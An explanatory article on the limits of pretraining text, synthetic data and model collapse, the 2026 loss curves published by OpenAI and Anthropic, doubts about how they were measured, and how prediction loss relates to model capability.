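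Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) found in *Repetition over Diversity* that training repeatedly on the best part of 500 million German web documents beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered set. The advantage remained after seven passes. This is consistent with Mohri and colleagues, who found the same advantage for filtered text at low budgets and also repeated the unfiltered text.

The experiments on language support only part of the theory of data selection. Good filters save a lot of computing power, but when computing power is plentiful, they don't make up for the text they discard. None of the experiments shows the exponential fall in loss that the theory allows.

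Unlike scrambled text, false text can teach a model errors that increasing its size won't fix. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. In a small check, Mohri and colleagues had a language model judge web pages related to exam questions. For each astronomy question, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Their theory implies that a filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, which is hard when most answers are already right.

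### Text written by models

Models can also write training text, and this supply has no obvious end. The main objection is that a model can't add information about the world that it never received. It can also lose information it did receive. Suppose a word makes up one token in 1,000, and a model that has learned this writes 1,000 tokens. The word has a 37 percent chance of not appearing, and if it doesn't appear, a second model trained only on this text will never learn it. Over several generations of models, rare words and facts disappear. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse.

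*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a later, more pessimistic theoretical result called "strong model collapse", in which even a small share of synthetic data leaves an error that no amount of additional data removes. For example, if people use a word 2 percent of the time, and a tenth of the training text comes from a model that uses it 3 percent of the time, a learner that can't tell the sources apart will converge on 2.1 percent. The paper also analyzes how synthetic data can help, using a much simpler model than a language model.

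*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on training data that was up to 50 percent synthetic. Performance stayed within 3 percent of the baseline with up to 20 percent synthetic data, and larger models tolerated about twice as large a share as smaller ones. This is good evidence that moderate amounts of synthetic data do little harm, but it shows no large benefit. Adding synthetic data until it makes up a fifth of the training text produces a dataset only a quarter larger than the human text alone.

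Kim and colleagues found that training on synthetic text clearly helped. They had a model with 300 million parameters generate text without a prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model had a lower loss than the one that generated the text, and roughly matched the loss of 3.43 they had estimated for an infinitely large single model. The best model of this size trained without synthetic text had a loss of 3.57. When an ensemble of eight models generated the text, the new model reached 3.36, close to the ensemble's 3.32.

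The synthetic text in this experiment contained no new facts, so the gain must have come from making better use of the original text. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that training on a teacher's output works like a hidden ensemble of teacher and student. They also kept the original text in the mixture, which prevents the loss of rare words in the example above. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likewise distinguishes a single round of synthetic data from the repeated rounds that most theories of collapse assume.

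Synthetic text can contain new information if something other than the model checks it. A program can run generated code or verify a proof, and developers can discard whatever fails. This probably explains why Villalobos and colleagues (2024) found reliable gains only in fairly narrow subjects such as mathematics and coding. History and medicine have no such easy test, and plausible errors could do the same harm as false web pages.

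### Limits of quantity, quality and method

The stock of human text is finite, but training on the rest of it may not lower the loss much. Going from 32 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would reduce the loss by about 0.03 nats under the original fit of the standard formula, and by about 0.01 under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and a model can gain a valuable skill even when its average loss falls only slightly. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if training data stopped at 300 trillion tokens, developers could keep making models larger and gain as much as they would from a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress leveled off. The limit on text matters sooner in Chinese and in specialized subjects, where filtering and repetition cannot supply facts that nobody has written down.

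Much of the apparent limit from low-quality data comes from a shortage of computing power. Irrelevant and badly written pages slow down small models, but large models can learn to ignore them. The limit that remains comes from text that is wrong in ways the model can't detect.

The limit that overfitting places on repeating text depends mostly on the training method, since stronger weight decay and ensembles raised it substantially. If Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency held for leading models, 300 trillion tokens would be as useful as about 1,550 trillion. With training data growing 2.2-fold a year, that would postpone the shortage by only about two years. Whether the gain holds at that scale is unknown, because the largest dataset they used to train models from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4's was 20,000 times larger.

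## What laboratories' own loss figures show

Small experiments can't settle how much the largest training runs still gain from pretraining, and until November 2026 the companies behind those runs rarely published their loss figures. Outsiders had to judge from researchers' remarks and the models on sale, and on that evidence many people concluded in late 2024 that pretraining was leveling off. OpenAI's figures later showed a long flat stretch around that time, followed by a steep fall in loss.

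### The plateau reports of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, he predicted that pretraining as we know it would end. He based this prediction on a limited supply of data, not on a floor on loss. Computing power keeps growing, he argued, but training data doesn't, because there is only one internet.

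Many people took GPT-4.5 as confirmation that scaling up pretraining no longer helped much. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model at the time. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founding researchers, wrote that each 0.5 increase in the version number meant roughly ten times as much pretraining compute. Yet many users found GPT-4.5 only slightly better than the older GPT-4o, although it cost 30 times as much per input token, and smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics. Raschka was among those who disagreed, arguing during 2025 that pretraining still worked but had become boring next to reinforcement learning.

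### OpenAI's 13 base models

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he wanted to encourage developers to use loss as a shared measure for limiting AI development.

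The approximate losses below come from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarizes Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss.

| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
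| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| Model behind the major mathematical results | 2026 | 0.76 | 2.14 |

The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent in the first row to 47 percent in the last. Pachocki associates the last figure, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.76, with a sudden change in ability. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with that loss, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat.

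Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting this code in those years, so reports of a plateau had a real basis. The company's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

But loss could fall below the plateau. The model at 0.76 predicts the same code with 0.15 nats less loss than GPT-4, so better training could remove at least a sixth of GPT-4's loss. Someone who had seen only the figures up to the end of 2025 might well have put the lowest possible loss near 0.9, and so mistaken a missed regularity for randomness, an error Crutchfield and Feldman warn about.

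GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats below GPT-4o's, so the larger run did improve prediction, even if users hardly noticed. By Karpathy's rule of thumb, computing power grew roughly tenfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and tenfold again from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The first increase lowered the loss by 0.08 and the second by 0.034, less than half as much. This suggests shrinking gains, but the estimate is crude because it rests on two steps and a rounded rule, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer in between.

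### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organization METR, measured the change in pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was in February 2026. Before it, the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year, and after it by about 0.156, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the breakpoint and about 14 percent a year after it. They excluded an unreleased internal model from the fit.

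Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The wide range is unsurprising with so few models, only a handful of which came out after the break.

The slope before the break also averages a fast period and a slow one. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most 15 months apart, and then by 0.008 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. Part of what looks like an unprecedented acceleration may be a return to the pace of 2022.

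METR's chart uses release dates, but a company can build several products on one base model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, as they would if they shared a base. In that case, some of the 13 points are repeated measurements of one training run. These repeats flatten the early line, but they don't show that OpenAI tried a larger run and gained nothing.

A less dramatic explanation of the break is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied all the accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three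 or four months. That would have left time for at least one further scale-up, using computing power that had become available during the stall. gw calls the catch-up explanation the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

GPT-4.5 fits this account. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5's loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. So OpenAI could already train a model this good at prediction in early 2025, but it went back to releasing models with a higher loss, presumably because GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 only brought OpenAI's released models back to GPT-4.5's level.

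If OpenAI was catching up, an average over a longer period reflects the underlying pace better than either of METR's slopes. The loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.07 nats a year between GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4.5 and the model at 0.76, depending on the starting model. This is two to three times METR's earlier slope and less than half its later one.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026, allowing a comparison with OpenAI's, and METR then updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less marked than OpenAI's. According to METR, one reason may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

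The loss of Anthropic's models didn't fall steadily from one product to the next. oaoage notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its update (often called 3.6) and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had nearly the same loss.

The weaker break at Anthropic is some evidence that OpenAI was catching up, since an industry-wide advance would probably have bent both curves by similar amounts. But OpenAI may instead have found better methods that Anthropic didn't have. Loss figures from 2027 could help distinguish the two explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, its progress should slow once it has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power, while better methods could keep the loss falling quickly.

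Pachocki takes the second possibility seriously. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an interview in which Pachocki warned that AI systems might soon produce a series of pretraining advances and greatly speed up the fall in perplexity. Pachocki said the models don't yet direct research programs, but they do help turn a researcher's idea into something that works. The capability indexes from METR and Epoch AI show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

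Comparisons between the two companies need care because each measures loss on its own code. Mowshowitz considers only the shapes of the curves meaningful. Even the slopes depend on the tokenizer, because longer tokens increase both the losses and their yearly declines. The ratio of the later decline to the earlier one would not change with token length, so it is a safer basis for comparison.

### Doubts about the measurement

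Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as doubtful but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it held out little code.

To estimate the effect of a small sample, suppose the test set had only 10,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 nats. If the tokens were independent, the random error in a model's average loss would be 2/√10,000, or 0.02 nats. Tokens from the same file resemble each other, so the real error would be larger. But every model is tested on the same tokens, and those that are hard for GPT-4 are usually hard for its successors too, so the differences between models' average losses are more precise than the averages. Sampling error could easily produce the gap of 0.002 between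 GPT-4o and o3. It is unlikely to explain the fall of 0.14 from o3 to the model at 0.76, especially since the models in between also improved.

A small set of code from one company can be unrepresentative. It may contain an unusual amount of one programming language or style, and a model that happened to learn that style would look better than it is. The private code has one advantage over the novels and web pages in earlier studies, because public crawls are unlikely to have collected it. That advantage would shrink if OpenAI trained its newer models on other parts of its codebase, because they could learn its function names and conventions there.

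OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o used o200k, which has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary tends to pack more text into each token, which raises the loss per token.

If each token from the new tokenizer holds 3 percent more code on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.878 in the old units, an improvement on GPT-4 of 0.032 nats instead of 0.006. The same correction would lower GPT-4.5's loss to about 0.850 and raise its gain over GPT-4 from 0.034 to 0.060, which removes much of the apparent drop in returns on computing power. An uncorrected change of tokenizer would therefore make the plateau look flatter than it was and exaggerate the break that followed. It could not produce the break by itself, because OpenAI changed the tokenizer in 2024 and the steep fall began in 2026.

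Ord also objects that OpenAI measured loss on code, while recent models train with more emphasis on code. A model's loss on a subject falls when it trains on more of that subject, even if it gets no better at anything else. A rough illustration applies the data exponent of Hoffmann and colleagues to code alone. If a developer raised the share of code in a fixed amount of training data from 10 to 30 percent, the model would train on three times as much code, and the part of its loss on code that comes from limited data would fall by about a quarter.

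Patel and Han compared text collections by benchmark scores instead of loss because of the same difficulty. Raschka treats the choice of how much code to include as one of the ordinary ways pretraining improves. A better choice helps people who use the model to program, but it is weak evidence of how well models predict text in general.

Ivanov provides the best available check on this objection. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on nine datasets, which he grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous material. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. All the test data postdated the models' training data, and he adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three groups correlated strongly, though correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker.

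A strong correlation alone would be weak evidence, because a trillion-parameter model is likely to beat an 8-billion-parameter one on every kind of text. Ivanov's estimate of how fast capability rises at a fixed loss is stronger evidence, because it hardly depended on which group of texts he used. If a growing emphasis on code had lowered the newer models' loss on code without making them more capable, capability should have risen more slowly at a fixed loss on code than at a fixed loss on web text.

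Ivanov concludes that the choice of code probably doesn't matter much. But his margin of error is wide enough that he could have missed a modest effect, and OpenAI may have changed its training mixture more than the developers of open models did.

None of these doubts is reason enough to dismiss the recent fall. The tokenizer and the training data mixture both make the size of the break uncertain, and the figure of 7.1 is much less certain than the direction of the curve.

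### What a curve over time leaves out

The chart plots loss against time, so it would not show the returns from more text even if the loss were measured perfectly. A new base model usually differs from the last in size, training data, design and training compute. To measure the return on any one of these, we would need to know how much of it went into each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

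An invented example shows how loss can fall faster each year even as returns from added computing power shrink. Suppose a model starts 0.40 nats above the loss floor, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes 20 percent of the remaining gap. The first three increases lower the loss by 0.080, 0.064 and 0.051 nats. If the developer takes three years over the first increase and makes the next two in a single year, the loss falls by 0.027 nats a year and then by 0.115. Someone who saw only the losses and their dates would report a fourfold acceleration, although each increase lowered the loss by less than the one before.

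The limited information about compute suggests that size alone doesn't explain the recent progress. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a fifth of what Mohri and colleagues estimate for the largest pretraining runs. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁶ operations could train a model with 500 billion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens, roughly the amount DeepSeek reports.

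Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. This makes it hard to use the falling loss as evidence that adding text still helps, because a developer can lower the loss without new text, for example through better filtering, stronger weight decay or a better network design.

Context length also affects loss, particularly on code, where a line may depend on a definition in another file. If OpenAI gave newer models more of the codebase as input when it measured their loss, part of the fall in loss would come from longer context rather than better training.

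The curve shows that the loss floor for this code is below 0.76 nats per token, but nobody knows how far below. KIberblick reports that Pachocki expects further abilities that would change the field when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. This is a guess about capability, so it doesn't indicate where the loss will stop falling.

The assumed floor determines how we should read the fall in loss so far. The table compares three hypothetical floors. The last column assumes the loss keeps falling from 0.76 at METR's recent rate of 0.156 nats a year.

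| Assumed floor | GPT-4's excess loss | Share removed by the model at 0.76 | Years until the loss reaches the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 71% | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 29% | 2.3 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 16% | 4.9 |

If the floor is 0.70, OpenAI has already removed most of the excess loss and can reduce the loss only slightly further, but if the floor is 0.40, most of the excess remains. The figures fit both cases equally well, because a curve that has recently been getting steeper doesn't show where it will flatten. The floor, whatever its value, is for one company's code, which is probably far more predictable than novels or conversation. Since the loss can't go below zero, it can't keep falling at the 2026 rate for more than about five years.

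## Whether a floor in loss would limit capability

A floor in loss would limit what AI systems can do only if their abilities depend closely on how well they predict text. In real models, capability has often risen while loss hardly changed, and in 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models fell faster without a matching jump in capability scores. This evidence counts against the old argument that abilities must depend closely on prediction because a perfect predictor of human writing would write like a human.

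### Imitating people and predicting them

If a model reached the floor, its probabilities would be exactly right, and text sampled from it would have the same statistics as the text it learned from. If one student in a hundred solves an exam problem, one in a hundred of the model's attempts would succeed, and a proof that no living mathematician could write would practically never appear. On this argument, more training text brings a model closer to the level of the people who wrote it but can't take the model past them.

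Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can demand more skill than writing it. He gives the example of a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" only has to choose two primes and multiply them, but the predictor sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. If it can't divide, it has to guess among the 24 primes small enough to be the lesser factor, at a loss of about 3.2 nats. A predictor that can factor the number has no loss on the factors. Similarly, scientists can read their results off an instrument, but a predictor would need to understand the chemistry to predict them.

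The two arguments are compatible, because Yudkowsky's is about the skills that training rewards and the other is about what a trained model writes. A model that had learned to factor numbers could still continue a child's homework with a child's mistakes, since those are the most likely continuation.

Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't show that training will produce the skills it rewards. The factors of a 600-digit product are fully determined by the product, so they add nothing to the floor, but no known method could find them on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. The information-theoretic floor doesn't account for how much computation a prediction takes, so some excess loss may never be removable. In experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues, models from 2022 beat people at next-token prediction. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that prediction isn't capped at human level, but it also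 shows that a model can predict text better than people do without surpassing them at other work.

A model at the floor can outperform the writers it learned from without further training. Suppose that 60 percent of writers answer a question correctly and the others split evenly among four wrong answers. A perfect predictor then has an irreducible loss of 1.23 nats on the answer. But a program that always takes the model's most probable answer will be right every time on such questions. This works only when the mistakes are scattered enough that the correct answer is the most common one. If 60 percent of writers share a misconception, the program will always repeat it.

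From text alone, a base model can learn from more books than anyone could read, cancel out some of the authors' errors, and acquire skills that the authors did not need. It can't learn the result of an experiment that nobody has run, unless the result follows from what people have already written. It also can't learn from its own mistakes, because the text records other people's attempts.

Post-training can supply that last kind of information. If a model finds a valid proof once in 200 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have a 99.3 percent chance of including one, and a program that checks proofs can identify it. Reinforcement learning can then make successful attempts more common. OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76 has solved mathematical problems that people had long failed to solve, so systems that start from human writing can clearly surpass it. Those results don't show what the base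 model could have done without post-training.

### Long tasks and small errors

Small gains in reliability can matter a great deal in long tasks. In the toy example of worked mathematics, raising a model's reliability per step from 99 to 99.9 percent lengthened the problem it could finish with even odds from about 69 steps to about 693. For a reliability of *p*, the number of steps is

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

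A 50 percent chance of finishing is too low for many jobs, though. The more reliable model has at least a 98 percent chance only on jobs of up to about 20 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they gave models both the plan and the necessary knowledge. The input contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In every turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total.

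Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right every time, including quite small ones, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The benefit of making the models larger was substantial, but it would have barely shown up in a one-step test.

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, but in these experiments it fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by rewriting the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Apart from any difficulty with the record's length, models made more mistakes when it contained more mistakes. Increasing model size didn't remove this effect, but models that reasoned before answering avoided it. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in a single reply, GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet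 432. These experiments therefore suggest that both larger models and better post-training help with long tasks.

The assumption that one error ruins the task matters as much as the reliability figure. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by FAR.AI, keeps that assumption but lets the chance of doing each step well enough depend on success in earlier steps. The LessWrong essay *how to game the metr plot* rejects the assumption, arguing that software and science are more like adding to a house than completing a chain of steps, so a worker who improves things more often than they break them can eventually finish a very large project.

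Small gains have a different value in that picture. If each step either improves the house or does equal damage, raising the share of good steps from 99 to 99.9 percent only increases net progress per 100 steps from 98 to 99.8, while raising it from 49 to 51 percent turns steady decay into steady growth. Real work probably lies between the chain and the house, since a programmer can fix a bug that a test reveals but not one that nobody notices. The tenfold gain from 99 to 99.9 percent is therefore an upper estimate for tasks where the model can check its work.

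### Smooth curves made of sudden steps

A related effect occurs during training. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens instead of the average. They trained models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, in more than 110 runs. They first analyzed a run in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from a mixture of Chinese, English, mathematics, books, papers and code, and they scored checkpoints saved during the run on the same held-out tokens.

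The loss on a typical token stayed high for a while, dropped over a short stretch of training and then stayed low. Wang and colleagues fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

loss = *after* + (*before* − *after*) × [1 − σ(λ(*t* − τ))].

Here *before* and *after* are the two flat levels, *t* is the training step, and τ is the midpoint of the drop, which the researchers call the token's learning time. λ sets how sudden the drop is, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from zero to one. When they repeated the training with different random starting values, the same token's loss dropped at a similar time. This suggests the timing depends mainly on the text.

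The curves dropped in much the same way once they were aligned by learning time. Many tokens were learned early and fewer and fewer later, roughly following a power law. Combining the typical drop with this distribution of learning times closely reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell, whether the variable was the training step, the amount of data or the size of the model.

Average loss can fall smoothly even if the loss on each token drops suddenly. Suppose each of 1,000 test tokens has a loss of 5 nats until the model learns it and 1 nat afterwards. If the model learns 100 of them with one doubling of training, 80 with the next and 64 with the one after, the average loss falls by 0.40, 0.32 and 0.26 nats. Much later, a decline of only 0.004 nats would still mean that the model's probability for one token in a thousand had risen from 0.7 percent to 37 percent.

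This pattern would let a model gain definite new skills while its loss barely moves. The skills may not be useful, because a token learned late may be part of a rare surname rather than a crucial line of a proof. The fits also can't show where the floor is, because a token whose loss has never dropped may be unpredictable, or the model may learn it only with more training.

Using the learning times to give more weight to samples whose tokens were about to become learnable made the loss on held-out text fall 11 percent faster. How quickly training text improves a model therefore depends partly on the order in which the model receives it.

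### Capability gains at nearly constant loss

The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 provide the clearest evidence that capability can change independently of loss. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. OpenAI's base-model loss was almost flat during most of that period. The table combines OpenAI's published losses with Epoch's scores.

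| OpenAI model | Loss | ECI score | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 118.6 | No |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.91 | 125.8 | No |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 | 128.3 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.3 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.2 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 146.8 | Yes |

The score rose by 14 points from GPT-4o to o1 with no change in loss. It rose by about half as much from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when the loss fell by 0.08. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored nearly 10 points lower, and Epoch's margins of error for the two models don't overlap.

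Anthropic's models show the same thing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, though Anthropic did not use the same test settings throughout. Epoch's public scores are similar, at 130.0, 134.1 and 141.6. According to Techkoll's summary, Kaplan explains that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while hardly changing the loss, so loss leaves out much of what makes models capable.

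Reinforcement learning leaves the loss unchanged partly by definition, since laboratories measure the loss before that stage begins. The empirical finding is that the later stages added so much capability.

The timing supports Kaplan. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. Epoch's scores are consistent with the first claim. OpenAI's best general models gained about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then about 15 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's gained about 12 a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, then about 13 a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5. nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning on reasoning gave both companies the same boost at different times.

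But the boost may not be general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress. Three had sped up, and the curve that fitted them best gave reasoning models a separate trend, which began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

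Epoch also cautions that reinforcement learning grew at the same time as models began to write out their reasoning and developers used more computing power on each answer. Its figures can't show how much each change contributed.

### The break that capability scores missed

The reverse happened in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) showed a break. The MCI comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had some reason to expect a break, because a model that predicts text better is probably more intelligent in at least some respects.

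In a December 5, 2026 research note that Techkoll summarizes, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed as an explanation that models differ in a second ability, how effectively they use additional output tokens. Getting better at this can raise a model's benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly.

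A model may be poor at giving the product of two six-digit numbers immediately but good at writing out the partial products and adding them up. Its loss on text that gives only the product measures the first ability, while a benchmark that allows written working also measures the second. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports Pachocki's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce the model's perplexity. Two models with equal losses could therefore differ greatly in how much they benefit from 10,000 tokens of working.

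On this account, OpenAI mainly improved how its models used output tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mainly improved prediction in 2026, so the combined score rose without a new break. The hypothesis fits the curves, but it was devised after they were known, and it appears in a type of note that METR says it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Researchers could test it by making models answer immediately, without any working. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should follow the loss more closely and show the 2026 break.

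There are also more mundane explanations. Only a few models have come out since the break, and developers may need time to adapt post-training to a stronger base. The benchmarks may also be too easy to show the improvement, and Kinniment and colleagues' title says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". ECI scores depend on how the index's makers model test difficulty, so a straight line in ECI doesn't show that usefulness is growing at a constant rate.

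### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's estimate for open reasoning models is the only direct one of how fast capability rises when loss stays the same. He fitted his 19 models with a formula of the form

ECI = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date.

The estimated yearly gain at a fixed loss, *c*, is 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

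The best open models have improved by 13.3 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Ivanov estimates that the gain at fixed loss is 52 percent of that trend, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. It would be 42 percent of Epoch's trend for the best models of all kinds, which is 16.6 points a year.

If open models stopped improving at prediction but their other progress continued at this rate, their scores would still rise by about 21 points in three years, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale. Ivanov's conclusion for policy is that a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

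He doubts that the figure applies directly to closed models, or to a case where laboratories could improve only post-training and reasoning. The figure is based on 18 months of releases, and he left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. Restricting the data to one laboratory changed the result noticeably, although 52 percent stayed within the margin of error.

The formula has further weaknesses. It uses release date to stand for everything besides loss that changes over time, which could include training on the outputs of stronger closed models. Progress from that source would run out if the closed models stopped improving. The percentage also compares a trend across all 19 models with a trend among only the best. Finally, adding the terms assumes that a year of progress in post-training adds the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one, which is a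 central point in dispute.

Ivanov also mentions the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A laboratory trying to comply with a perplexity limit might look for subtler ways to raise its model's measured loss without losing ability.

### Why prediction may still set the pace

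Pachocki's position is compatible with all the gains from reinforcement learning. He holds that these methods mostly harness what pretraining produces, and if so, better pretraining gives them more to work with. Raschka finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with models' apparent performance on real work. Kaplan stresses what loss misses, but writes that it can predict a model's strength after pretraining.

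OpenAI's models give this view some support. Among the four non-reasoning models in the table, those with lower loss always scored higher. GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, but it scored nearly 9 points more than GPT-4o. Some of that gain must come from better post-training, because GPT-4o's own score had risen to 129.8 by November 2024.

A plausible mechanism is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps. A base model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, so training almost never has a success to reward. At 80 percent per step, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts. Better prediction could therefore make a task trainable, and the gain would show up only after post-training. A weak base model doesn't make success impossible, because developers can start with easier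 problems or reward partial progress.

If this mechanism is important, a floor in loss would limit capability more than Ivanov's figures imply. Post-training would continue to raise scores for a while, until there were too few successes to build on. If each skill learned in post-training instead brings the next one within reach, the floor would matter less and less.

Pachocki's best evidence is the series of mathematical results that began when OpenAI's loss reached about 0.76. But OpenAI was improving its other methods at the same time, so we can't tell how much the lower loss contributed. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Loss can rank models fairly well and still be useless for predicting when a particular ability will arrive.

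### What "scaling alone" would have to mean

People who argue about whether "scaling alone" can reach some level of ability often use the phrase in incompatible ways. In the narrowest sense, it means training a larger network on more text and using the base model as it is. Leading laboratories don't build products that way, so even a firm plateau in base models would be little evidence about their systems. In the widest sense, it includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools, better data and new network designs. Almost any progress then counts as scaling, so no result could refute the claim that scaling is enough.

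To make the claim testable, researchers would have to fix the network design, the method of choosing text, the post-training recipe and budget, and the number of tokens a model may write before it answers. They would then increase only the network's size and the amount of pretraining text, by a stated factor. They would also have to name the tasks and pass marks in advance and include some long tasks, since Sinha and colleagues' results show how a one-step test can hide a difference.

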